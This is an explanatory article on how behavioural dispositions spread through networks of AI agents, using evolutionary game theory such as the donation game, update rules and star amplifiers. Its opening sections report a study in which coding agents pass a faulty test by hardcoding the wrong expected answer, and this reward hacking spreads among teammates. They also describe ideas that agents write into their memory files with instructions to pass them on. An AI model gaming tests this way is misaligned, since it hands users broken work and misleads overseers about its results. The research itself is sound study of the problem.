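# How interaction networks among AI agents shape which behavioural dispositions spread

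## Dispositions, copying and networks: the ideas needed

An AI agent is a language model that runs with instructions, memory and tools and acts over several steps, for instance by writing a program, testing it and submitting it. Companies now run many agents side by side. The agents read each other's files and reuse each other's methods, and developers train some models on other models' output. A habit that starts in one agent can therefore spread to others. How far it spreads depends partly on the habit and partly on the network, meaning who works with whom and who copies whom.

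Suppose two coding agents get the same problem, and one of the tests that will grade their code contains a mistake. One agent does what its user would have wanted. It writes correct code, fails the faulty test and reports the mistake. The other adds a line that returns the wrong answer the test expects, and passes. An automatic checker marks the honest work "rejected" and the cheat "accepted", and the rest of the team reads both before making its own attempt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, set up this situation with thousands of agents, and the cheating spread.

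### Dispositions and what they cost

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way. In an AI agent, it can be stored in the weights (the numbers set during training), the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions), memory files, or the context (the text the model is currently working from). In mathematical models, an agent is any player that holds a strategy, and the strategy is its disposition.

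Researchers call the cheat in the example reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Reporting the faulty test is a safe but costly disposition, because it prevents harm to others but lowers the agent's own score, speed or profit. That loss depends on the scoring as much as on the act. If the checker gave full marks for reporting a broken test, the agent would lose nothing by doing so.

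### How a disposition passes between agents

The quickest channel is the context. An agent reads a teammate's code or message and copies the behaviour, and the influence lasts roughly as long as the text stays in its context. Vaid found that after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record of teammates' work. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%.

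Memory files can last much longer. Many agents keep notes on disk and reload them at the start of each session, so a note survives when the operator wipes the context and persists until somebody deletes or overwrites it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread this way: each agent writes the idea into its memory and configuration files, along with an instruction to pass it on. But a file preserves only what an agent writes down, and in Vaid's study the notes evidently carried little of the cheating.

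A system prompt lasts even longer, since it comes at the start of every session. Operators copy prompts that seem to work, and a program can do the copying for them. A disposition that spreads this way lasts until the operator changes the prompt.

Users can spread a disposition without any agent changing. If a million people move from a cautious model to a bolder one, bold behaviour becomes more common. This shift lasts only while those users stay with the bolder model, and they can leave quickly.

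The most lasting channel is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. When those examples are another model's outputs, the process is called distillation, the model that produced them is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new tendency is carried into every conversation and every copy of the student. Removing it requires more training or a return to an earlier version, because wiping a context or editing a file leaves the weights unchanged. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat does lasting damage if it ends up in a training set.

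### When copying becomes selection

If copying goes on for long enough, a population of agents can evolve in much the sense that biologists give the word. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals differ in form or behaviour.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects their success.
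3. Differential success: some types leave more offspring than others.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population changes. For AI agents, "offspring" means any later agent that carries the disposition. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed a cultural one, so a disposition can be inherited through copied text instead of genes. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

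The experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) clearly shows all three conditions. It ran 20 agents for 25 rounds, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with variation only in their system prompts. Agents dropped out during the run, and each replacement got an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The copying supplied inheritance, and choosing profitable parents supplied differential success. In a comparison version, the experimenters removed two agents a round at random and also picked the parents at random. Prompts still varied and still passed from parent to child, but profit no longer affected which ones were passed on. Any change in that version is drift, the biologists' word for change by chance alone.

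The philosophy of biology chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes that the argument is conditional. If a population meets the three conditions, it evolves. Whether a given group of AI agents meets them must be checked case by case. The argument also doesn't establish whether the result is good for anyone. A type can spread while making the whole population worse off, as a very small game shows.

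### The donation game in a well-mixed population

In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give another player a benefit *b*. A defector does neither. Let *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Two cooperators get 2 each, because each receives 3 and gives up 1. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Two defectors get 0 each. So two cooperators do better than two defectors, but each player gains 1 by switching from cooperation to defection, whatever the other does.

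Now put 101 agents in a well-mixed population, one in which everyone is equally likely to meet and copy everyone else. Each agent plays each of the other 100 once, and its payoff is its average per game. If there are *i* cooperators, then a cooperator meets *i* − 1 others of its kind and a defector meets *i* of them:

cooperator's payoff = 3(*i* − 1)/100 − 1

defector's payoff = 3*i*/100

The difference between the two payoffs does not depend on *i*, so the defector is ahead by 1.03 whether cooperators are common or rare. Of this, 1 is the cost of donating, which the defector avoids. The other 0.03 arises because a cooperator cannot donate to itself, so it has one fewer cooperator among its partners than a defector has.

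| Cooperators among 101 agents | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.67 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.73 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A defector in a population with 90 cooperators gets a high payoff of 2.70. But suppose the agents practise payoff-biased imitation, which means that the better another agent is doing relative to them, the more likely they are to copy it. Cooperators then become defectors more often than the reverse. As cooperators become rarer, the population moves down the table and the defectors' payoff falls towards zero. At every stage, a single agent would gain nothing by switching back to cooperation.

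### The Fermi rule

"A probability that rises with how much better they are doing" needs a formula before anyone can calculate with it. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took one from statistical physics, the Fermi function. Choose two agents at random. One of them compares payoffs and takes over the other's strategy with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

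The parameter β ≥ 0 sets the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs make no difference and *p* is one half. As β grows, the agent with the lower payoff becomes almost certain to copy the one with the higher payoff.

If β = 1 and a cooperator looks at a defector whose payoff is 1.03 higher, the cooperator switches with probability *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−1.03)), or about 0.74. The defector looking at the cooperator switches with probability 0.26. With β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47, so an observer would need to watch many encounters to notice any bias.

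This means that "cooperation dies out" is a statement about odds. In a finite population, a lone cooperator's strategy could still spread to everyone by luck. The chance that one newcomer's type takes over the whole population is its fixation probability. If payoffs made no difference, every agent's type would be equally likely to take over, so this probability would be 1/*N* in a population of *N*, or 5% for 20 agents. For the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, Traulsen and colleagues' formula gives a lone cooperator among 19 defectors a 4.5% chance at β = 0.01, about 1.3% at β = 0.1, and roughly one in five billion at β = 1. The odds therefore depend heavily on how strongly agents respond to payoffs. For language models, this should be measured rather than assumed, because an agent that never sees anyone's score cannot respond to scores.

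Agents also copy behaviour for reasons unrelated to payoff. In contagion by exposure, an agent adopts a behaviour because it has seen or heard of it. In conformity, an agent adopts the majority behaviour more often than that behaviour's share of the population would predict. If 60% of an agent's teammates use a shortcut, an agent that copies a teammate at random will use it 60% of the time, while a conforming agent will use it more often, perhaps 80% of the time. Either process can spread a disposition that lowers payoffs or preserve a safe one that payoff-biased imitation would have eliminated.

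### Two networks, not one

Real populations are rarely well mixed. Researchers usually describe them with a graph, a set of points (the agents) with lines between some of them. The review *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010) describes a well-mixed population as the special case in which every agent has an equally strong line to every other. But a line can mean at least two things, and treating them as the same causes a lot of confusion.

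Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, placed the same individuals on two graphs. The interaction graph shows who meets, plays or trades with whom, and so who affects whose payoff. The copying graph, which they call the "replacement graph", shows who can take over a disposition from whom. In their model, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma such as the donation game evolves less easily whenever the two graphs differ. The simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* (2023) mostly match this result, with some exceptions where a wide mismatch did no further harm to cooperation or even helped it.

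Among people the two graphs often overlap, since we tend to pick up habits from those we deal with. There is less reason to expect this overlap among AI agents. A purchasing agent may negotiate repeatedly with a seller's agent without ever seeing its system prompt, while two agents at rival firms that never exchange a message may run on prompts from the same public collection. Copying can also go only one way, as when a student model takes on its teacher's tendencies through distillation.

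### The shape of a network

An agent's neighbours are the agents directly linked to it, and its degree is how many neighbours it has. A hub is an agent with far more neighbours than most. Clustering is the extent to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another.

Three kinds of network recur. A lattice is a regular grid on which every agent is linked to those nearest it. On a triangular lattice, for example, each agent has six neighbours in a ring around it, each linked to two of the others, so 6 of the 15 possible links among them exist, a clustering of 40%. In a random network, links are placed by chance. With 256 agents and six links each, any two neighbours of the same agent have only about a 2% chance of being linked. An agent's degree, the number of links it has, is usually fairly close to the average in a random network. In a scale-free network, most agents have a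 few links and a handful have a great many. The number of agents with a given degree falls off as a power of that degree, so with an exponent of 3, agents with 20 links are an eighth as common as agents with 10. A model whose outputs are used to train dozens of others is a hub in the copying graph, even if it never interacts with any of them.

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found that a small fraction of links between distant parts of a tightly clustered lattice makes the typical path between two members about as short as in a random network, as Centola and Macy (2007) recount in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. A disease or a piece of news can then cross the whole population in a few steps.

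Centola and Macy argued that how a behaviour spreads depends on how many sources a newcomer needs. In a simple contagion, contact with one carrier is enough. In a complex contagion, the newcomer has to see the behaviour in two or more different carriers, perhaps because it is risky, or not credible until several others vouch for it. If each exposure to a simple contagion has a 10% chance of taking hold, ten exposures to one carrier give a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For a complex contagion the chance would be zero, because repeated exposure to the same carrier still counts as one source.

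Suppose agents are arranged in a ring, and each reads the work of the two nearest agents on each side. An agent adopts a new practice only after seeing two others use it. If two adjacent agents have adopted the practice, the next agent along reads both of them and adopts it too. The agent after that then has two adopters within its reach, so the practice spreads around the ring. If a link to the far side replaces one of the local links, a simple contagion, which needs only one adopter to spread, would also start spreading there. A complex contagion would not, because the agent on the far side sees only one adopter. The missing local link may also slow its spread near the original adopters.

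That result assumes a strict threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long links instead speed up the spread when adoption is slightly noisy, meaning that agents occasionally adopt below their threshold. A long link can then start adoption in a distant part of the network. Noise seems the safer assumption for language models, which commonly give different answers to the same prompt.

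### Who gets the benefit

In the donation game, a player gives something up to benefit another player. Plenty of safe behaviour among AI agents has this structure. For example, an agent that warns its teammates about a malicious software package spends time on the warning, and its teammates benefit. The interaction graph can keep such a disposition from dying out, because neighbouring cooperators receive each other's benefits. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues showed in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006) that this can outweigh what each cooperator gives up when agents have few enough neighbours.

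Other safe acts help only outsiders, such as users or the public. The agent that reports the faulty test spares its user a broken program, but its teammates gain nothing. In a game with *c* = 1 and the benefit of 3 going to the user, the reporting agent has a payoff of −1 and the cheating agent a payoff of 0, whoever their neighbours are, because no agent's payoff depends on any other agent's act. Clustering honest agents together, or rearranging the interaction graph in any other way, therefore cannot give them a higher payoff than cheats. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, an honest agent that compares itself with a cheat switches with probability 0.73, whether it is in a lattice, in a random network or next to a hub. The copying graph still affects how fast and where cheating spreads.

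Changing the payoffs or the copying can help. The user might run hidden tests that the cheat fails, so that the cheating agent bears the loss. The user might also stop using models that cheat, which makes the user's judgement part of the selection. Both remedies depend on the user finding out about the cheating. If an agent copies by some rule other than payoff, the loss may not affect what it copies.

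The same behaviour can benefit both neighbours and outsiders. A warning about a malicious package protects the team's customers as well as the team. Honesty towards a customer also benefits an agent's neighbours if one agent's cheating would lead the customer to cancel the whole team's contract.

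## When helping neighbours pays: the donation game on a graph

Payoff-biased imitation drives cooperators in the donation game out of a well-mixed population, but cooperators can survive on a grid, where players meet and copy only their neighbours. Jack and Brockmann, who built an interactive demonstration of this effect, credit it to Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 *Nature* paper, "Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos".

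Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* describes the game on a square grid. Each cell holds one player, who plays with the players in the eight surrounding cells. The cell then goes to whichever of these nine players scored highest. The rules involve no randomness, so the outcome depends only on the starting pattern and the payoffs.

When a straight front separates cooperators from defectors, a cooperator on the front has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5*b* − 8*c*. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3*b*. The cooperators advance if 5*b* − 8*c* > 3*b*, which means *b* > 4*c*. They can hold the front at much lower benefits, down to *b* = 1.6*c*, because a front-line cooperator has neighbours one row back who deal only with cooperators and earn 8*b* − 8*c*. A lone defector behind the front is more dangerous, because it earns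 8*b*, more than anyone else on the grid, and takes all eight cells around it. The defectors in the new block then earn less than it did, because they have each other as neighbours, and the one in the middle earns nothing.

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak recount in *Evolutionary graph theory* (2007) that such grids produce a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, chaos, or shifting, kaleidoscopic patterns, depending on the payoffs. But cooperators last only in a narrow range. In his online tutorial, EvoLudo, the mathematician Christoph Hauert gives a rough limit for the survival of clusters, which works out to the same *b* > 4*c* in the donation game. Noise in the copying or in the grid tends to shrink the range further.

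### The rule *b*/*c* > *k*

Nowak and May's players always copy the best scorer, however small its lead. In their 2006 paper, Ohtsuki and colleagues went to the other extreme and assumed weak selection, meaning the game only slightly changes an agent's chance of being copied. An agent's fitness, which sets that chance, is 1 − *w* + *w* × payoff, with *w* close to zero. They justify this assumption by arguing that many things affect success and any one game contributes only a little.

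The model also needs a rule for who copies whom. In death–birth updating, a random agent drops out and its neighbours compete for the empty site, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. The review *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also describes this rule in social terms. A random individual decides to change its strategy and copies one of its neighbours, favouring those that do well, regardless of its own payoff.

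If every agent has *k* neighbours, and the population is much larger than *k*, the result is that selection favours cooperation when

*b*/*c* > *k*

"Favours" here means that a lone cooperator among defectors has a fixation probability above 1/*N*, the value for a type that payoffs neither help nor hurt, and that a lone defector among cooperators has one below 1/*N*. Even when both conditions hold, most lone cooperators die out.

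An exact calculation is easy on a ring because the descendants of one cooperator always form a single block. On most other graphs the block breaks into pieces, and there are too many possible patterns to track. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which records how often neighbouring pairs match and uses that to estimate how often larger patterns occur. Their supplement gives the algebra, but the main step needs only some counting.

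Consider what happens to a site when its strategy changes. If a defector becomes a cooperator, it must have copied a cooperator, so it starts with at least one cooperating neighbour. Any of its other *k* − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability *q*(C|D), the chance that a defector's neighbour is a cooperator. If a cooperator becomes a defector, it must have copied a defector, and each of the other *k* − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability *q*(C|C), the corresponding chance for a cooperator. Under weak selection the two kinds of switch happen almost equally often, so the number of matched cooperator pairs settles where gains balance losses:

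1 + (*k* − 1) × *q*(C|D) = (*k* − 1) × *q*(C|C)

So among *k* − 1 neighbours, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than a defector does. If each agent has four neighbours and half the population cooperates, then among three of those neighbours a cooperator has on average two cooperators and a defector has one. If only a tenth of the population cooperates, the averages are 1.2 and 0.2. Cooperators end up together in this model because agents copy their neighbours, without any agent recognising cooperators or seeking them out.

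Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site next to both of them. The departed agent gave both the same benefit, so any difference in benefits comes from their other *k* − 1 neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector does, so it gains an extra *b*. It also gives up *c* for each of its *k* neighbours. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore *b* − *ck*, which is positive when *b*/*c* > *k*.

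The game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 therefore meets the condition on a ring, where *k* = 2, but not on a grid where each agent has four neighbours. Fewer neighbours are better because a cooperator gains only the one extra cooperator from its surroundings, but gives up *c* for every neighbour it helps. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that the condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if *b*/*c* exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* measures how closely related they are. On a graph, 1/*k* takes the place of *r*. Biologists use the term network reciprocity for the way a graph can favour cooperation.

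Pair approximation ignores closed loops of neighbours, which are common in real networks, so Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule by simulation. They used rings, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks with 100 and 500 members, and estimated each fixation probability from a million runs. The rule held up well, with *k* as the average degree where degrees varied. But *b*/*c* > *k* was necessary and not quite sufficient, because the true threshold was somewhat higher, especially in the smaller populations and in irregular networks with many links.

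### Small populations and dense networks

A later formula accounts for the size of the population. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, show that if all *N* agents have *k* equally strong links, the condition is

*b*/*c* > (*N* − 2) / (*N*/*k* − 2)

For a very large *N*, this condition reduces to *b*/*c* > *k*. In a population of 100, the gap between the two conditions grows quickly as links are added.

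| Neighbours per agent (*k*) | Threshold for *b*/*c*, *N* = 100 | Threshold for *b*/*c*, *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 20.8 |
| 40 | 196 | 43.4 |
| 50 | none | 55.4 |

At *k* = 50 and *N* = 100 the denominator is zero, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour helping. With that many links, an agent helps its rivals as much as its allies. Above *k* = 50 the threshold becomes negative, so selection can favour spite, an act that lowers the payoffs of both the agent and its neighbours.

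This matters for teams of AI agents, which are often small and densely connected. A hundred agents that all read and write to one shared channel have *k* = 99. How much it helps to split them into groups depends on the size of the groups. For two equal groups with almost no contact between them, Allen and colleagues find that *b*/*c* must exceed (*N* − 2)²/4, or 2,401 for 100 agents. For 25 groups of four with very rare contact between groups, their formula for equal groups gives a threshold of about 3.1.

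The formula also shows that cooperation can be "favoured" by only a small margin. Suppose there are 100 agents with four neighbours each, a cost of 1, and a selection strength of 0.01, so that one unit of payoff changes an agent's reproductive rate by 1%. At *b* = 5, just above the threshold of 4.3, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is about 1.09%, compared with 1% for a neutral type. At *b* = 3, it is about 0.86%. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) cautions against ranking networks by threshold alone for a similar reason. The threshold marks where the fixation probability passes 1/*N*, but doesn't show how fast the probability rises beyond that point.

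### How much rests on the update rule

Birth–death updating reverses the order of the two events in each step. An agent is first chosen from the whole population to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. This change makes almost no difference in a well-mixed population, but Ohtsuki and colleagues found that on a graph it prevents selection from ever favouring cooperators, however large the benefit of cooperation.

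This follows from the counting argument. A cooperator now competes with a defector next to it, and either may replace the other. Among their other *k* − 1 neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, which gives it an extra *b*. But the defector also collects *b* from the cooperator it competes with, so the two benefits cancel and the cooperator is left with its costs. Under death–birth updating, the competitors are both neighbours of an empty site, so a cooperator does not necessarily give *b* to the defector it competes with.

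When all agents have the same degree, birth–death updating never favours cooperation, even if the cooperators start in a cluster. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proves this for every starting arrangement.

The outcome depends on whether payoffs affect the first event or the second, rather than on whether birth or death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four rules, which differ in the order of the two events and in whether payoffs affect birth or death. The network can help cooperators if payoffs affect the second event, but if they affect the first, the condition for favouring cooperators is the same as in a well-mixed population. Candidates for the first event come from the whole population, while in the second event the neighbours of a single site compete with one another.

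Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied a rule they call imitation, in which a random agent either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probability proportional to fitness. Here the condition is *b*/*c* > *k* + 2. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators facing them, so they are less likely to switch, and cooperators need a larger benefit to compensate. With four neighbours, *b*/*c* must exceed 4 under death–birth and 6 under imitation, while no ratio is high enough under birth–death.

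Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call this sensitivity "especially troubling", because no natural population keeps to a strict order of one birth and one death. They proposed a mixed rule. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, take up the same problem, with each step following death–birth with some fixed probability and birth–death otherwise. Under weak selection, the effects of the two rules add up. By a rough calculation, cooperators in a large population where everyone has *k* neighbours need *b*/*c* above about *k* divided by the share of death–birth steps. With four neighbours and an even mixture, that threshold is 8. A little birth–death updating therefore raises the threshold only slightly, and cooperation becomes impossible only as the share of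 death–birth steps goes to zero.

For AI agents, the update rule depends on how someone runs the system. If a new agent starts with no record and adopts the method of a successful neighbour, the rule is close to death–birth. If an agent keeps its method unless a neighbour's looks better, the rule is closer to imitation. If a company picks successful agents from its whole fleet and installs each one's prompt on a random neighbour, the rule would be birth–death. With the same agents, links and payoffs, selection could favour cooperation under death–birth but never under birth–death.

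### A formula for any network

Real networks have uneven degrees and links of different strengths. Allen and colleagues found a formula that covers all of them, provided that selection is weak, updating is death–birth, and every link works equally in both directions. The formula uses the number of steps two random walkers take to meet when they start on two different agents. At each step, a coin toss decides which walker moves to a neighbour of its current position, and it is more likely to follow a stronger link.

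Each walker traces a strategy's history backwards, from an agent to the neighbour it copied, then to whoever that neighbour had copied, and so on. Where walkers from two agents meet, the agents' strategies have a common source. If the walkers usually meet soon, the agents are likely to have the same strategy. Allen and colleagues proved that, when payoffs have no influence, the expected meeting time equals the expected total time that the two agents spend with different strategies.

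Write *t*ₙ for the average meeting time of two walkers who start at opposite ends of an *n*-step random walk. Selection favours cooperation, if *t*₃ is larger than *t*₁, when

*b*/*c* > *t*₂ / (*t*₃ − *t*₁)

The formula compares a cooperator with an agent two steps away, because the two compete for the same empty site. The cooperator always incurs the cost *c*, whereas its rival incurs it only when it also cooperates, so the cooperator's extra cost grows with *t*₂, the time the two spend with different strategies. The cooperator receives help from agents one step away, and its rival receives help from agents three steps away from the cooperator. If agents one step away share the cooperator's strategy more often than agents three steps away do, the cooperator gets more help than its rival, and *t*₃ − *t*₁ measures how much more.

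For a network where everyone has *k* equal links, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) lists the three times as *N* − 1, *N* − 2 and *N* + *N*/*k* − 3. With 100 agents and four neighbours each, they are 99, 98 and 122. The two-step time is slightly below the one-step time because a two-step walk sometimes ends where it started. The threshold is 98/(122 − 99), again about 4.3.

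The general formula's main addition is that strong pairs matter. The threshold depends roughly on how likely an agent's chosen partner is to pick that agent back. With *k* equal links, the chance is 1/*k* and the threshold is *k*. If each agent instead has four neighbours but deals with one of them ten times as often as with each of the others, and is correspondingly more likely to copy it, the threshold in a large population falls from 4 to about 1.6. As the favoured link grows stronger, the threshold approaches 1, at which any act whose benefit exceeds its cost would be favoured.

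A simple count of links can therefore mislead. Allen and colleagues looked at records of which Grevy's zebras associate with each other. When they linked every pair ever seen together, the network was so dense that it behaved like a well-mixed population. Giving preferred companions more weight produced a network for the same herd that could promote cooperation. A log of which AI agents have ever exchanged a message could mislead in the same way.

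They also computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of between 100 and 150 members. In 71% of them cooperation could succeed if *b*/*c* was high enough, and the threshold was always above the average degree. In the rest cooperation could not succeed however large the benefit, which is also true of a star, where every link connects to a single hub. Average degree predicted the threshold only loosely. Even a full list of members' degrees doesn't determine it, because some six-member networks with identical lists have different thresholds.

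The formula is exact only in the limit of weak selection, but in simulations it remained accurate when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5%. For stronger selection there is probably no efficient method, since earlier work showed that the general problem has none unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the random-walk approach to games whose payoffs change over time.

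### Copying from strangers

So far each agent has copied from the same agents it plays with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco dropped this assumption in 2007. Each agent in their model has *h* partners on the interaction graph and *g* role models on the copying graph, and *l* agents are both. Under death–birth updating, weak selection and a large population, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation when

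*b*/*c* > *hg*/*l*

If the two graphs are identical, then *h* = *g* = *l* = *k* and the condition reduces to the earlier rule. If each agent has six partners and six role models, the threshold is 6 with full overlap, 12 with three agents in common, and 6 × 6/1 = 36 with only one. In that last case, an act that costs 1 has to be worth more than 36 to each partner. With no overlap, cooperation cannot win, however large the benefit.

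The reason is that agents come to resemble each other only by copying. A partner that an agent never copies is no more likely to be a cooperator than anyone else in the population. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site, the cooperator therefore has on average *l*/*g* more cooperating partners than its rival. This is one extra cooperator when the graphs coincide, and 1/6 in the example with a single agent in common. In that example, the cooperator gains *b*/6 from its partners and loses 6*c*.

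Partners and role models count equally in this formula. With two agents in common, the threshold is 16 for eight partners and four role models, and it stays at 16 if those numbers are swapped. The simulations in the companion paper support this. Under imitation, the condition becomes *h*(*g* + 2)/*l*, and partners count more than role models. With two agents in common, the threshold is now 24 for eight partners and four role models, but 20 if those numbers are swapped. For six partners and six role models with one agent in common, it rises from 36 to 48. Birth–death updating never favours cooperation here either.

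One of the exceptions in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* is a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pool. When players played only with their immediate neighbours, cooperation first fell as the copying network widened, then partly recovered or at least stopped falling.

A shared leaderboard can create a harmful mismatch between whom agents work with and whom they copy. If a thousand agents each work with four others but can copy the prompts of the top scorers in the whole population, the copying graph links everyone to everyone. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that the population then behaves as if it were well mixed, even though the interaction graph is sparse and looks ideal for cooperation.

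### The snowdrift game

Clustering doesn't help cooperation in every game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift, and if either shovels, both get home. Getting home is worth *b*. Shovelling takes effort *c*, which the two split if both shovel. A driver who shovels alone still gains *b* − *c*, which is better than staying stuck. So each driver does best by shovelling if the other won't and staying put if the other will. Two coding agents blocked by the same broken build are in a similar position.

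In a well-mixed population, this keeps some cooperators around because whichever type is rare does better. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the two types earn the same when 80% of the population cooperates. If *c* rises to 2.8, that share falls to 12.5%.

Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that a lattice often hinders cooperation in the snowdrift game. *Cooperation in structured populations*, Hauert's tutorial on that work, shows simulations of the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma side by side on regular lattices. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma benefit from forming compact clusters, as EvoLudo also illustrates, but in the snowdrift game the lattice tends to reduce their numbers and can eliminate them.

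The case with *c* = 2.8 helps show why. In a well-mixed population of defectors, a lone cooperator earns 0.2 per game and nearly everyone else earns nothing, so its strategy spreads. On a grid with four neighbours, it earns 0.8 in total, but each neighbour earns 3 because the cooperator has cleared the road for them. It can copy only those neighbours, and only they can copy it, since the defectors who earn nothing are too far away. Two adjacent cooperators earn 2.2 each, which is still less than their defecting neighbours earn.

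Here too the result depends on the update rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that under weak selection and death–birth updating, local structure also helps cooperators in the snowdrift game. In a large population where everyone has four neighbours, who are both partners and role models, a cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector if *b*/*c* exceeds 1.1, compared with 1.5 in a well-mixed population. Unlike in the donation game, cooperators can have the advantage even if the partner and role-model graphs share no links. Hauert and Doebeli's finding therefore rules out the general claim that local interaction is good for cooperation, but it doesn't show that structure always harms cooperation in the snowdrift game.

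### Safe acts that benefit only outsiders

In all these results, *b* counts only what an agent's partners in the network receive, so reporting a faulty test for the user's sake has *b* = 0. Allen and colleagues' formula then gives the honest type a fixation probability below 1/*N* on every network with more than two members. When all agents have the same number of equally weighted links, the shortfall doesn't depend on that number, so it is the same with two neighbours each as with sixty.

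When an act helps both neighbours and outsiders, only the benefit to neighbours affects whether selection favours it. Suppose that, for each teammate an agent warns about a malicious package, the agent's payoff falls by 1 and that teammate's payoff rises by 2, and that the warning also saves the public 50. In a large population where every agent has four teammates, the ratio of a teammate's gain to the agent's loss is 2, below the threshold of 4, so selection works against the warning. If the public passed some of its 50 back to the team, for instance by paying more for agents that give warnings, each teammate's gain might rise above 4, and selection on the same network would then favour the warning.

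## Networks with hubs: stars, scale-free graphs and a model of the AI development race

When every agent has the same number of equal links, a trait that disadvantages the agents that have it and helps only outsiders spreads equally poorly whatever that number is. Many real networks are less even. A few agents may have most of the links, or copying may run in only one direction. The same disadvantage can then matter more, less or not at all.

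### A fixed cost and no benefit to neighbours

The standard model for this case is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. At each step one agent reproduces, and its copy replaces another agent chosen at random. An agent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, which is *r* for the newcomer's type and 1 for everyone else. The value of *r* doesn't depend on an agent's neighbours, unlike payoffs in the donation game.

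In a well-mixed population, the number of agents of the newcomer's type goes up *r* times as often as it goes down. The newcomer is like a gambler who starts with one coin, wins each bet with odds of *r* to 1, and plays on until they have either *N* coins or none. The chance of ending with *N* is

*ρ* = (1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

As *r* approaches 1, this approaches the neutral value of 1/*N*.

Suppose there are 100 agents and a safe habit lowers its holder's fitness by 5%. For a safe newcomer among unsafe agents, *r* is 0.95 and the formula gives about a 0.03% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral type. For an unsafe newcomer among safe agents, *r* is 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and the chance is about 5%. An unsafe newcomer is therefore about 160 times as likely to take over as a safe one.

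Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, put the Moran process on networks, where an agent's copy replaces one of its neighbours (birth–death updating). They proved that the formula still holds if and only if every agent is equally exposed to replacement by its neighbours' copies. Rings and grids meet this condition, as does any other network where all agents have the same number of equally strong links. On all these networks, the safe newcomer still has 3 chances in 10,000.

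A star does not meet this condition. A trait that starts in a leaf, one of the agents around the hub, can reach another leaf only by taking over the hub and then being copied from it before a different leaf overwrites the hub. As EvoLudo's *Evolutionary amplifiers* explains, the trait's relative fitness, *r*, counts once at each stage, so on a large star the trait spreads roughly as if its relative fitness were *r*². The unsafe newcomer's chance of taking over rises to about 10%, and the safe newcomer's falls to about 4 in a million.

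Lieberman and colleagues call such a network an amplifier of selection, because it helps advantageous newcomers and hinders disadvantageous ones. A suppressor of selection does the opposite. In their simulations, scale-free networks of 100 agents amplified small advantages nearly as much as a star does, but hardly amplified large ones.

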